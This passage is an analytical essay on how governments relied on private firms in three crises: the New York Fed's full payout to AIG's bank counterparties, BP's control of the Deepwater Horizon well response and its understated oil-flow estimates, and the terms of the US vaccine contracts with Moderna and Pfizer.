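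AIG had already been trying to get the banks to settle for cash, according to the House Oversight Committee (2012). When the Fed's governors in Washington approved Maiden Lane III, they expected the New York Fed to negotiate a discount. An adviser drew up scenarios in which the banks gave up between $1.1 billion and $6.4 billion. On 5 and 6 November New York Fed officials called eight of the 16 banks. The eight largest included Bank of America, Barclays and the French bank Calyon, according to Central Banking's *Fed counters criticisms of AIG rescue*. The Swiss bank UBS was willing to take 2 percent less if all the others did. On 7 November the New York Fed stopped seeking a discount and agreed to pay in full.

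### The inspector general's criticism

Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general for TARP, told Congress that the New York Fed's own policy choices had "severely limited" its chances of getting a discount from AIG's bank counterparties (*Statement of Neil Barofsky*, 2010). He said officials insisted on treating all the banks alike, so any bank could block a discount for everyone. They told the banks that taking part was voluntary, and would not use the Fed's power as regulator of several of the banks. They also refused to threaten an AIG bankruptcy because they had no plan to carry out the threat.

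Barofsky contrasted this with the October meeting at which Paulson and the regulators pressed nine large banks into accepting government capital. Neither Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, nor Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, took part in the calls about AIG, and Barofsky said the banks' chief executives did not either. He accepted that the New York Fed's concerns were valid and that nobody could know whether a tougher approach would have saved money.

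GAO later interviewed 14 of the 16 banks. Officials said they had given every bank they contacted the same message, but the banks' accounts suggested that the New York Fed had asked only five of them for a discount, with varying firmness. Two banks said officials had hinted that they might lose access to emergency help if they refused, which the officials denied. One said it had offered a 2 percent discount but was then told that the New York Fed had decided to pay in full.

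The New York Fed understood from France's bank regulator that French law barred the country's banks from accepting a discount unless AIG was bankrupt. French officials later told Barofsky that an exception had been possible and that they had not "slammed the door", though any deal would probably have needed the agreement of all the banks.

### The New York Fed's defence

Officials answered that they had no time and almost no bargaining power. AIG was due to announce a huge loss on Monday 10 November, and officials expected rating agencies to downgrade it unless they had a rescue plan ready. A downgrade would have forced AIG to find billions more in collateral. Officials told GAO that missing the deadline would have cost more than the best discount they could have hoped for. They also thought it wrong for a regulator to force banks to give up money they were owed under contract.

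The figures support much of this defence. The CDOs had lost $32.5 billion in value, and the banks as a group held $35.0 billion in cash against that loss. If AIG had failed, they could have kept the CDOs and enough cash to cover the loss. They would have lost their protection against further falls, but an adviser's most pessimistic forecast valued the CDOs at about $27 billion, less than $3 billion below the price Maiden Lane III paid. The least the banks as a group should have accepted, k in the bargaining formula, was therefore close to full value.

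But some banks were in a much weaker position than others. On 24 October one held cash worth only 44 percent of its loss, while another held 197 percent. Investors were still worried about AIG, since on 7 November insurance against its default cost about 43 times as much as in January. A poorly covered bank therefore had good reason to accept a discount, but the New York Fed insisted on equal treatment and gave it the same deal as a bank whose cash more than covered its loss.

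The New York Fed had also weakened its own position in September. It had expected private lenders to rescue AIG and had no plan of its own. When the lenders withdrew, it lent AIG $85 billion, largely on the terms they had been discussing. AIG used $20.2 billion of New York Fed money to post collateral to the banks. By November the banks were much safer, and nobody would have believed a threat to let AIG fail, because that would have put the New York Fed's own loan at risk.

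### Which explanation fits

Officials probably did not set out to enrich Wall Street. Foreign banks got the same terms as American ones, and Geithner denied that helping the banks was a relevant consideration. But the money did reach the banks, and Barofsky was right that it did so regardless of what officials intended.

Cultural capture fits some of the evidence. Officials treated the banks' contracts as almost untouchable, and most of the banks they telephoned could refuse without explaining themselves to anyone senior. But a cautious lawyer with no friends in banking might have given the same advice. And if ties to Wall Street made officials lenient, Paulson should have been the most lenient. Yet he took a hard line with the banks in October, while the New York Fed under Geithner, who had never worked for a Wall Street bank, was much gentler in November. The comparison is imperfect, because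 Paulson was asking banks to accept money and the New York Fed was asking them to give some up.

Dependence and poor preparation explain most of what happened. If the New York Fed had prepared a plan before September, it could have asked the banks for a discount while they still feared AIG's collapse. A tougher negotiator in November might have saved a billion dollars or more, but probably not the tens of billions that some critics had in mind. Officials may have given up on a discount after two days partly because they shared the bankers' outlook.

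The Fed at first refused to name the banks, warning that naming them could destabilise AIG and the markets. AIG published the names after pressure from Congress and the public, and Barofsky found no sign of harm.

At the time of his testimony, the Treasury expected to lose more than $30 billion on its AIG investments. By the end of 2012, the government had sold its last AIG shares and reported an overall profit of about $22.7 billion, though a discount would still have left taxpayers with more.

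### What studies of connections have found

In *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Amir Kermani, James Kwak and a colleague (2016) tried to measure the value of knowing an official. They compared the share prices of financial firms that had earlier connections to Geithner, for example through meetings, with those of other financial firms after news broke in November 2008 that he would be nominated as Treasury Secretary. The connected firms gained about 6 percent more after the first full day of trading and about 12 percent more after ten trading days. Their shares did worse than expected when news of Geithner's tax problems later threatened the appointment.

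The government also announced a rescue of Citigroup that weekend, which may have raised big banks' share prices and makes the first result harder to interpret. The later fall is useful evidence because it came from separate news about Geithner. Still, share prices measure investors' expectations, which may have been wrong about what Geithner would do. Investors may also have expected Geithner to ask familiar bankers for advice, which would help those firms without any intention to favour them.

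Research on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, is more reassuring. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) tracked the careers of US bank regulators using a large collection of online CVs. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if officials went easy on banks to win jobs there. This suggests that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when the rules are strict. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found that financial firms tended to reduce their risk after hiring a former regulator.

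Neither study directly tests what happened in 2008, because they mostly concern regulators who moved to firms, while Paulson and Kashkari moved from a firm to the government. They also do little to test cultural capture, because an official who admires bankers may defer to them without wanting to work for a bank.

### Hiring people and hiring firms

Hiring an official from Goldman carries different risks from hiring BlackRock as a contractor. A former banker on the public payroll works only for the government, and the law can require him to sell his shares or stay out of a decision, but he keeps his outlook and friends from banking. BlackRock still had other clients and its own profits to consider while it worked for the Fed. A contract can require such a firm to separate its teams and limit its trading, and the government can replace the firm if another can do the work.

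Contractors and staff hired from Wall Street meet different needs. A few experienced bankers can tell a minister whether an offer is reasonable, but they cannot value thousands of securities in a week. BlackRock had the staff and systems to do that, so the New York Fed was buying capacity as well as expertise. The Fed still needed its own people to judge the work and the price. Its staff bargained some fees down by comparing them with what other clients paid, but they could not always find a similar portfolio.

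Kwak's remedies are mostly aimed at officials. He suggests longer bans on lobbying one's former agency, recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds, and appointing people inside an agency to argue against its prevailing view. These might make officials more sceptical of a bank's advice, but they would not remove the conflict between the interests of BlackRock's clients. Separating BlackRock's teams would reduce that conflict without making New York Fed officials any more willing to argue with a bank.

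## BP's control of the Deepwater Horizon response

In 2008 the financial firms that helped the government worked for it under contract. In the Gulf of Mexico, BP was repairing its own well, and it proposed nearly every step between the explosion on 20 April 2010 and the final sealing of the Macondo well in September. A Coast Guard admiral had to approve each step, but for the first five weeks hardly anyone in the government could judge whether the proposals would work.

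Staff at the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reconstructed the approval process in a draft paper, largely from interviews. BP's engineers in Houston wrote a detailed procedure for each operation. Officials there from the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and the Coast Guard checked it for hazards, approved it and sent it to the Unified Command in Louisiana, which brought together federal, state and company officials. The regional director of MMS or his deputy reviewed it again before the admiral gave final permission.

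BP's plans went through several approvals, but these covered only safety and compliance with the rules, which the Minerals Management Service (MMS) saw as the limit of its job. One of the agency's four or five employees in Houston compared the work to standing in a hurricane. Another MMS employee said he could count on one hand the colleagues he would trust to make the key decisions.

### The blowout preventer and the containment dome

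BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, first tried to close the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves on top of the well that should have sealed it. Transocean had changed the plumbing without properly recording it, and for nearly ten days engineers trying to close one valve were using a panel that controlled a different one, used only for tests. Harry Thierens, the BP vice-president in charge, wrote that he had "lost all faith in this BOP stack plumbing". MMS officials were in the operations rooms but described themselves as observers. By 7 May BP had almost given up on the preventer.

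BP started drilling a relief well on 2 May. Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, insisted on a second one as a backup, and a rig began work on it two weeks later. An official could ask for a backup well without knowing much about drilling.

BP began considering the containment dome on 25 April. It already owned several domes, which it had used on shallow-water leaks after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and it adapted one in about ten days. MMS and the Coast Guard approved the procedure, but no official properly reviewed BP's plan for hydrates, which form when gas meets cold seawater. BP planned to pump warm water into the dome once it was in place, but the hydrates formed while crews were still moving it. Because hydrates are lighter than water, the 98-ton dome began to float up toward the ships. Engineers regained control and set it down on the sea floor.

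BP had said publicly that the dome would collect about 85 percent of the oil, but the ship above it could process only 15,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of the flow the government now estimates.

A better review might not have changed much, because BP had no other method ready and the dome did not threaten the well. But the attempt delayed measurement of the flow. On 1 May BP had asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to examine the blowout preventer and measure the flow, but then cancelled, saying it needed to focus on the dome. Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill* describes the method, which used sonar and acoustic sensors on an underwater vehicle. Woods Hole did not take the measurement until 31 May.

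### The top kill

BP's next big attempt was a top kill, in which it pumped heavy mud into the well in late May. A "junk shot" of rubber and golf balls can help by partly blocking the oil's path. The industry had used both methods before, but not at this depth.

Paul Tooms of BP told the commission's staff that the top kill was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels of oil a day were flowing. Engineers from the government's national laboratories used the official estimate of 5,000 in their own calculation and concluded that a fairly modest pumping rate would be enough. On the day the operation began, a BP engineer told a senior official that it would fail above 13,000 barrels a day. The official replied that a government team was about to publish a minimum estimate of 12,000 to 25,000. The engineer thought there might be some margin, and the work went ahead.

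Government scientists worried that the junk would get stuck and block the mud. On 25 May a BP employee assured them that the junk shot was "not an option under consideration". That day BP obtained approval for a junk shot as a contingency, according to the timeline in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015). The scientists had no formal role in approvals, so they could object to a procedure without knowing that somebody else was approving it.

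Admiral Mary Landry gave final approval for the top kill, and pumping began on 26 May. Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, had put the chance of success at 60 to 70 percent. An MMS employee who worked on the operation thought the chance was below 50 percent, and one of BP's contractors thought it was "tiny". Over three days BP pumped mud into the well at up to 80 barrels a minute and injected debris, but the oil kept coming. Scientific American credits Steven Chu, the Energy Secretary, with stopping the operation, while BP executives and some of Chu's advisers recalled that both sides had agreed to stop.

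### How much oil was leaking

On 24 April BP and the Coast Guard estimated the leak at up to 1,000 barrels a day. According to *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, that number apparently came from BP with no supporting data. Two days later a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) emailed the Coast Guard's scientific coordinator a one-page warning that the leak was several times larger.

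He had watched video of the oil leaving the broken pipe. He assumed an opening 40 centimetres wide, a speed of 15 centimetres a second and a mixture that was half oil and half gas. The opening's area is about 0.126 square metres, so the flow of oil was

0.126 × 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0094 cubic metres a second

or about 5,100 barrels a day. He thought the speed could be anything from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which would give 2,400 to 10,200 barrels. He also left out a second leak, at a kink in the pipe. He called the figure a very rough estimate, but it became the official one for a month.

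Scientists outside the government made higher estimates as soon as they had video of the leak, although BP had said that nobody could measure the flow accurately. BP released 30 seconds of video on 12 May. Within a day, Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, had used a computer to track the billows in the plume and estimated that about 72,000 barrels of oil and gas were leaving the end of the pipe each day. If half of that was oil, the pipe was leaking 36,000 barrels of oil a day. After BP released video of the second leak, he told Congress that the two leaks together were releasing about 50,000 barrels of oil a day.

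The government set up a Flow Rate Technical Group on 19 May and made Wereley a member. The group's first estimates were also too low. Its video team published only a range of minimum figures, although several members had made maximum estimates above 50,000 barrels a day. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* attributes the early underestimates to poor video and the complicated shape of the flow.

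| Date in 2010 | Source of the estimate | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | up to 1,000 |
| 28 April | Coast Guard, from the NOAA scientist's note | 5,000 |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, Florida State University, from the size and colour of the slick | 26,500 |
| 19 May | Steven Wereley, from BP's video | about 50,000 |
| 27 May | Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000–25,000 |
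| 10 June | Flow Rate Technical Group | 20,000–40,000 |
| 15 June | Flow Rate Technical Group and Chu's team | 35,000–60,000 |
| 2 August | Flow Rate Technical Group and Chu's team | 62,000, falling to 53,000 |

The government, like BP, withheld information. Officials said they had planned the clean-up for a worst case, which a Coast Guard report of 23 April put at 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, but the government never gave the public a worst-case figure. People told the commission's staff that NOAA had asked to publish its long-term worst-case models and that the White House budget office had refused.

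### What each barrel was worth

BP had a large financial interest in the estimate of how much oil had spilled, because the Clean Water Act sets the maximum penalty by the barrel. The ordinary limit was $1,100 a barrel, according to the Environmental Law Institute (2015), but it was higher for gross negligence. The environmental group Bellona (2015) reported that 3.19 million barrels could cost BP some $13.7 billion, or about $4,300 a barrel.

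A company that under-counted the flow by 10,000 barrels a day for the 87 days of the spill would leave out 870,000 barrels. This would lower its maximum penalty by about $3.7 billion at the higher rate, or by just under $1 billion at the ordinary rate. The actual penalty may be below the maximum, because the judge must also consider factors such as the company's efforts to limit the damage.

A low estimate in May did not directly reduce BP's penalty, since a court decided years later how much oil had spilled. But the court had to rely on evidence collected at the time, and BP could affect that evidence because it controlled the cameras and much of the data. An AI developer is in a similar position because it holds the logs of what its system did.

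At the trial in 2013, the government argued that 5.0 million barrels had left the reservoir, and BP argued for 3.26 million. One of BP's experts estimated the total by multiplying the amount of oil connected to the well, the fall in pressure, and the compressibility of the rock and fluids, meaning how much their volume changes under pressure. The more compressible the rock, the more oil had escaped by this method. BP's laboratory tests put the rock's compressibility at 6.35 microsips. The government pointed out that BP had called 12 the most likely value during the spill, and that the tests covered only three samples, taken from the sturdier rock because much of the rest was too fragile to test.

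In January 2015 Judge Carl Barbier found that 4.0 million barrels had left the reservoir. Both sides agreed to subtract 810,000 barrels that ships had collected, which left 3.19 million. He gave no calculation for his figure and said the amount could not be known precisely. His total was a million barrels below the government's, a difference worth $4.3 billion in penalties at the higher rate. Scientists have tended to support the government's estimate. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) supports a total of about 5.0 million.

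### What BP told Congress and investors

On 24 May 2010 BP told a House committee that 5,000 barrels a day was the "most scientifically informed judgment" and that later estimates had given consistent results. It later admitted that this was false. It had several internal documents with much higher estimates and had not shared them with the Unified Command. One document BP gave congressional investigators listed an expected range of 5,000 to 40,000.

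Doug Suttles claimed that nobody at BP in early May believed the flow was above 14,000 barrels a day. But at a briefing on 4 May, BP officials gave Congress a middle estimate of 40,000 and a maximum of 60,000. His claim is hard to reconcile with those figures, unless they were guesses about how bad the leak might become.

BP's exploration subsidiary pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts, including manslaughter and obstructing Congress, and was sentenced to pay $4 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. The SEC (2012) accused BP of telling investors the flow was 5,000 barrels a day when its own data showed it could be as high as 146,000, and BP agreed to pay $525 million. This payment is about a seventh of the $3.7 billion in the example above, so a fine of that size would not by itself remove the temptation to under-count.

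### Did the low figure delay the repair?

The commission's staff thought the low estimates had hindered planning for the dome and especially for the top kill. They also thought the estimates might have led BP to misread the top kill's failure as a sign that the well was damaged below the sea floor.

Judge Barbier wrote that there was "no dispute that BP lied about the amount of oil", but found no proof that the lies had delayed the capping of the well. Marcia McNutt, who led the Flow Rate Technical Group, testified that nobody in the government had any confidence in the figure of 5,000 barrels a day. The junk shot might also have let the top kill work at flows above 15,000 barrels a day, and one attempt briefly seemed to work. The main alternative, a second blowout preventer on top of the first, was riskier and might have ruled out a top kill afterwards.

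The companies and states suing BP had to prove their case to the judge, which is a harder test than the staff applied. Officials also had some reason to say that BP had not fooled them, and the national laboratories did use 5,000 barrels a day in their calculations. BP's false figure probably did not decide anything on its own. But if officials had known in late May that 60,000 barrels a day were flowing, they would have had a simple explanation for the top kill's failure and less reason to fear that the well was damaged. They might then have tried to close it sooner.

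### How the government learned to overrule BP

On 10 May President Obama told Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to form a team to work with BP. Chu recruited scientists such as Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and later worked on putting out the Kuwaiti oil fires. Engineers from the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories moved into BP's building in Houston.

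The laboratory engineers had little influence at first, partly because they had to learn petroleum engineering. They worked on the eighteenth floor and MMS on the third, and one MMS employee who was there until early July never dealt with them. Their early work was mostly diagnostic. For example, Chu proposed using gamma rays to see inside the blowout preventer, and the images suggested that its main cutting valve had closed only partway.

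The commission's staff describe the night of 28 May as a turning point. BP's engineers were meeting behind closed doors to work out why the top kill had failed. Lars Herbst, the regional director of MMS, and Admiral Kevin Cook of the Coast Guard walked in and said they had a right to be there. BP's people were surprised, because officials had not insisted on being present before.

After that, BP had to present its plans to the scientists. Chu's advisers used the laboratory engineers' own analyses to make BP plan for things going wrong. A senior official described BP's earlier attitude as "hope for the best, plan for the best, expect the best". By mid-June the scientists could also formally request data and action from BP. The Coast Guard made the scientists' review compulsory that month, and from 8 July Admiral Thad Allen had to approve the key decisions personally.

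Meanwhile BP had turned to collecting the oil. On 3 June it fitted a smaller cap, the "top hat", which was soon sending nearly 15,000 barrels a day to a ship. Garwin had suggested drawing off more through the pipes on the side of the blowout preventer, and from mid-June a second ship took oil through one of them and burned up to 10,000 barrels a day. In early June Suttles and Hayward each wrongly predicted that the equipment BP was adding would catch the vast majority of the oil. A Coast Guard official said BP had not considered hiring ships chartered to other companies until the government pushed it to. A BP vice-president said the only limit was the number of suitable ships available.

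### The capping stack and the pressure test

The capping stack was a smaller blowout preventer that could seal tightly on top of the broken one. BP had discussed such a cap within a week of the blowout, but the failure of the top kill had made both BP and the government afraid to close the well. In June BP planned the operation with help from the national laboratories, which checked that the damaged preventer, leaning at two degrees, could bear the weight. Chu briefed the President, who approved the operation. The government made BP install two pressure sensors accurate to 2 pounds per square inch (psi), whereas the only sensor on the old preventer was accurate to 400 psi.

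Government scientists estimated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil broke through the sea floor. They decided to allow a leak of no more than 20,000 and agreed rules for the test with BP in advance:

- below 6,000 psi, BP would reopen the well within six hours;
- from 6,000 to 7,500 psi, it could stay shut for 24 hours;
- above 7,500 psi, it could stay shut for the full 48 hours.

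BP installed the stack by 12 July. The government delayed the test for a day to consider the risks that Exxon and Shell had raised, and a leak in the stack took another day to repair. BP closed the well on the afternoon of 15 July, and the oil stopped flowing.

The pressure was just over 6,600 psi, in the uncertain range. One government scientist estimated from his model that about 3,500 barrels a day were leaking into the rock. Garwin wanted BP to reopen the well at once and wondered whether it was already too late. After an hour and a half, Chu's advisers agreed that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen it. At that rate, the leak would have taken nearly six days to reach the 20,000-barrel limit, but several advisers doubted that the monitoring would detect a leak.

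Suttles heard about this and called Herbst, who studied the data and agreed with BP that the well should stay shut overnight. Admiral Cook then reminded the senior officials that the rules allowed 24 hours at this pressure, and they decided to wait.

That evening Steve Hickman of the US Geological Survey photographed the pressure graph in BP's offices with his phone and sent the picture to his colleague Paul Hsieh in California. BP had warned people not to share the results unless strictly necessary, because they could affect its share price. Hsieh modeled the reservoir through the night and found that the pressure was low because so much oil had already escaped, and that he could explain the readings without a significant leak. His model used a flow of 55,000 barrels a day. With the old figure of 5,000, the reservoir would have seemed almost full, and the low pressure would have looked much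 more like a leak.

The next morning BP and Hsieh each argued that the well was sound, and the officials kept it shut, reviewing the decision every six hours. BP was right about the well, contrary to what most of the government's advisers had thought. But without Hsieh's model, the officials would have had to choose between their own scientists' advice and the word of a company that had misled them about the flow.

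### The static kill and the relief well

On 19 July BP proposed a "static kill", which meant pumping mud into the well while the cap held the oil still. This would take much less force than the top kill. The government insisted that BP first finish lining and cementing the relief well, which was only a few feet from Macondo, and a tropical storm delayed that work.

On 28 July a vice-president of the company that owned one of BP's contractors wrote to BP, strongly advising against the static kill. He argued that the well was certain to withstand only the pressure it was already under. Tooms said the vice-president had privately told BP that he was only trying to protect his company from liability, but the commission's staff could not confirm this. The government approved the operation on condition that BP stop if the pressure reached 8,000 psi. BP began on 3 August, and in the first test the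 pressure rose by only about 35 psi. Two days later BP pumped in cement.

The relief well reached Macondo on 16 September, and BP cemented the bottom. Allen declared the well dead on 19 September, 152 days after the blowout.

### Unprepared, and slow to check

The commission's staff concluded that the industry was unprepared for a deepwater blowout and the government was unprepared to supervise the response, but that both improved impressively fast. BP's spill plan, which MMS had approved in 2009, ran to more than 500 pages, but according to Judge Barbier it offered only three ideas for stopping a deepwater leak at its source: close the blowout preventer, drill a relief well and bring in experts.

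The companies and states suing BP argued that it could have closed the well in 24 days if it had already owned a capping stack. If so, owning one would have cut the time the oil flowed by about 70 percent. Barbier agreed that having a stack, or even a plan for one, would have saved time, but no regulation required it and no other company had one ready. The industry later set up a company to keep such equipment available.

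Government review also caused some delay. Tooms blamed the delay on theoretical scientists, who in his view think about risk differently from engineers. Some of the laboratory engineers agreed that Chu's advisers could be a distraction, citing a pressure gauge that the advisers wanted in the top hat. The gauge occupied an underwater vehicle for days and was probably clogged. But according to the commission's other staff paper, readings from a sensor in the top hat produced the first accurate official estimate of the flow, so it is unclear whether the effort was wasted.

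The government delayed the capping stack by a few days and the pressure test by one more. On each day of delay, the well released at most about 53,000 barrels, minus whatever the ships collected. Officials feared losing a large part of the reservoir, which held about 110 million barrels. Counting only barrels, a day's delay was worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing a tenth of the reservoir by about half a percentage point. The one-day delay of the pressure test in July probably met that standard, since Exxon and Shell had raised risks that nobody had yet studied.

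## Buying COVID-19 vaccines from a few suppliers

In the Gulf, the government had to work with BP because the leak was in BP's well. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, no company had a vaccine, so governments could choose which companies to back and on what terms. But they had to choose before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and a new vaccine normally takes 10 to 15 years to develop.

### Operation Warp Speed

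In May 2020 the US Defense and Health departments announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to speed up the development, manufacture and delivery of vaccines. Its officials backed six candidates. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), they chose vaccines that provoke an immune response in different ways, which made it less likely that all of them would fail. Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a piece of the virus. AstraZeneca and Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, used a harmless virus to carry similar instructions. Novavax and Sanofi used a ready-made protein.

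Companies usually wait for trial results before making a vaccine in bulk, because the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails. Operation Warp Speed arranged for large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running, using advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a product before regulators approve it. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), the government awarded about $12.8 billion to develop and buy the first 600 million doses, 100 million from each of six companies.

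The Food and Drug Administration authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's a week later and Janssen's in February. The program aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but Pfizer and Moderna had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month (Craven, 2021, *GAO*). By 29 March, the total was 226 million, including Janssen's. Sanofi had a $1.8 billion production award but had not yet begun its final-stage trial. If the government had relied on Sanofi alone, Americans would have had no vaccine that spring.

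### What Moderna and Pfizer let the government see

Moderna had never brought a product to market when it accepted $430 million of public money in April 2020 for clinical trials and other development work. In August it signed a contract to supply 100 million doses. Pfizer, one of the world's largest drug companies, took no development money from the US government. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, told CBS in September 2020 that he had wanted to "liberate our scientists from any bureaucracy", since public money comes with demands for reports. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, accepted a German government grant of up to €375 million that month.

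The terms below come from GAO's review and the published contracts. Moderna's is a production contract with the U.S. Army Contracting Command (2020), and Pfizer's is in the Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020).

| Term | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| US development money | $430 million in April 2020, later increased | None |
| Price per dose, first 100 million | $12.25, plus $3 for authorization by 31 January 2021 | $19.50 |
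| When the government paid | At production milestones, before authorization | On delivery, after authorization |
| Officials in the factory | Yes | No |
| Reports | Daily check-ins, monthly reports, a government template for counting doses | Weekly production reports, in Pfizer's own format |
| Dealings with the FDA | Government could see and comment on all of them | Copies of filings and of the FDA's formal written replies |
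| Right to have another firm make the vaccine | If Moderna gave up production or went bankrupt | None |

Officials told GAO that funding development gave them insight into the other five companies that they lacked with Pfizer. But Pfizer agreed to use "diligent efforts" to warn the government of anything likely to shift its schedule by a week or more. In July 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech expected to make up to 100 million doses worldwide by the end of the year, according to BioNTech (2020). They halved that figure after trouble with raw materials. If government officials had been in Pfizer's factories, they might have spotted the trouble earlier.

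The government took much less financial risk with Pfizer. It would have paid nothing if Pfizer's vaccine had failed, but it would already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars if Moderna's had. Moderna's lower price is also somewhat misleading. The company earned the $3 per-dose bonus, so the first 100 million doses cost $15.25 each. Including the $430 million development award raises the cost to $19.55, almost exactly Pfizer's price, and later increases in that award raise it further.

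### Price

Moderna's contract let the government buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each without Moderna's further agreement. Pfizer's let the government request up to 500 million more, but each order needed Pfizer's reasonable acceptance and an agreed delivery schedule. Pfizer and the government also agreed that Pfizer's price of $19.50 a dose would not set the price in any other government contract.

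The U.S. government bought another 100 million doses from Pfizer in December 2020. By then other countries had placed large orders, and the contract gave Pfizer until the end of July 2021 to deliver the last of the new doses (U.S. Army Contracting Command, 2020). The price per dose is redacted in the published contract, but the total was $2.01 billion, including diluent and overseas shipping, so the price per dose was probably close to the earlier one.

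In June 2022 the government agreed to pay $3.2 billion for 105 million doses, including a version adapted to the Omicron variant. That is about $30.50 a dose, up from the original $19.50, according to VOA (2022). The price had risen 56 percent, while US consumer prices had risen about 14 percent. A month later Moderna sold the government 66 million doses of its own Omicron vaccine for $1.74 billion, according to Fortune (2022). That is about $26.40 a dose, 60 percent more than the old option price. The 20-month period covering Moderna's options had ended that spring.

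In 2020 Pfizer could justify its price by the risk of failure, but by 2022 it had a proven product, though the companies had to adapt the vaccine and were selling smaller quantities. Defense officials had told GAO that competition between several vaccines would make price gouging unlikely, but by mid-2022 there was less competition than they had expected. AstraZeneca's vaccine never received US authorization, and the FDA had restricted Janssen's because of a rare clotting disorder. Moderna and Pfizer were the only companies selling the government an Omicron booster that summer.

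### Liability and delivery dates

A company that sells a new vaccine to hundreds of millions of people could face a huge number of lawsuits. In the United States, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act protects makers of COVID-19 vaccines from most injury claims, and Pfizer's contract confirmed that this immunity applied. In the bargaining formula, immunity lowers k, the least the company should accept, so the public gave the firms something valuable on top of the price.

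European negotiators resisted industry pressure to copy the American approach. They kept the EU's rule that a producer is liable for a defective product, but the member states agreed to pay the compensation and the manufacturer's legal costs. The manufacturer still has to pay if it was grossly negligent, committed wilful misconduct or broke EU manufacturing standards.

The delivery dates in Pfizer's July 2020 US contract were estimates, and the company was not liable for delays caused by new data, regulatory guidance, manufacturing problems or other risks outside its control. These terms were reasonable for a vaccine still in early trials, but they meant that the government had no guaranteed dates around which to plan a vaccination campaign.

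### Patents and know-how

When the US government pays for an invention, the Bayh-Dole Act normally lets it "march in" and license others to make the product if the company will not supply it on reasonable terms. Drug companies dispute that a high price justifies marching in. KPBS (2020) reported that some companies in Operation Warp Speed had negotiated narrower march-in rights. Pfizer's contract excluded them altogether, on the grounds that the government was not paying for any inventions.

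Defense officials negotiated a fallback with the other five companies. Each had to license its formula and know-how to another manufacturer, which would sell only to the government, if it went bankrupt or if it could not supply enough doses and decided to stop making its vaccine. The fallback did not apply if a company had manufacturing problems but wanted to continue production, if it raised its price sharply, or if the government wanted more doses. Officials also admitted that another manufacturer would need its own expertise and facilities, and that it might be better to buy from a rival.

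Accounts differ on how much the government could learn about Moderna's methods. Officials told GAO that the technical data they received under the production contracts did not include the formulas or know-how. The advocacy group Public Citizen argues that Moderna's separate development contract gave a government agency the entire "vaccine recipe", with unlimited rights to share data that the contract had paid for. Both may be right, since they are discussing different contracts. Public Citizen also found an unclear limit on those rights, and the government never had another company make the vaccine.

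### Donations and secrecy

Under Pfizer's first contract, the US government could not resell the doses or use them outside the United States. Pfizer had reason to want this restriction because its American immunity from lawsuits would not protect it abroad. But the restriction also meant that the government would need Pfizer's agreement to donate spare doses.

If a freedom of information request covered documents Pfizer had submitted, the government also had to give the company 30 days' notice before releasing them. The published contract leaves out much of the delivery timetable and the conditions for ending the agreement. Secrecy makes it harder for other buyers to bargain, because a health ministry that cannot see what others paid has little idea of the lowest price a company would accept.

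### Buyers in a weaker position

In October 2021 Public Citizen's *Pfizer's Power* examined several unredacted Pfizer contracts. According to Democracy Now! (2021), the report covered agreements with the United States, Britain, the European Commission, Albania and five Latin American countries. Some governments had to waive sovereign immunity, which normally protects a state's property from seizure, so that Pfizer could pursue state assets in a dispute. Pfizer alone could also decide whose deliveries came first in a shortage. Roubein, in *Public Citizen Found Pfizer Attempted to Minimize its Risk and Maintain Secrecy*, adds that private arbitrators would settle disputes in secret and that Pfizer could block donations. Brazil, for example, needed Pfizer's permission to send its doses abroad or accept Pfizer doses from another country.

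A Pfizer spokesperson told the Washington Post that confidentiality clauses were standard in commercial contracts and helped build trust. The company also said it had no intention of interfering with any country's diplomatic, military or culturally significant assets. A company may reasonably want a way to collect a debt if it doubts that a country's courts would enforce a contract. But that does not explain why Pfizer needed control over donated doses, unless it was worried about legal liability in the country that received them.

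South Africa's contracts became public after a campaign group, the Health Justice Initiative, sued for them and the High Court in Pretoria ordered the health department to hand them over in August 2023. South Africa had paid Pfizer $10 a dose, about half the American price, although the African Union had reportedly been offered $6.75. It paid $10 for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, while the EU paid $8.50. For AstraZeneca's vaccine, which it bought from the Serum Institute of India, it paid $5.35, about two and a half times the European price. A South African official said he had been told the reason was that richer countries had helped to pay for the research.

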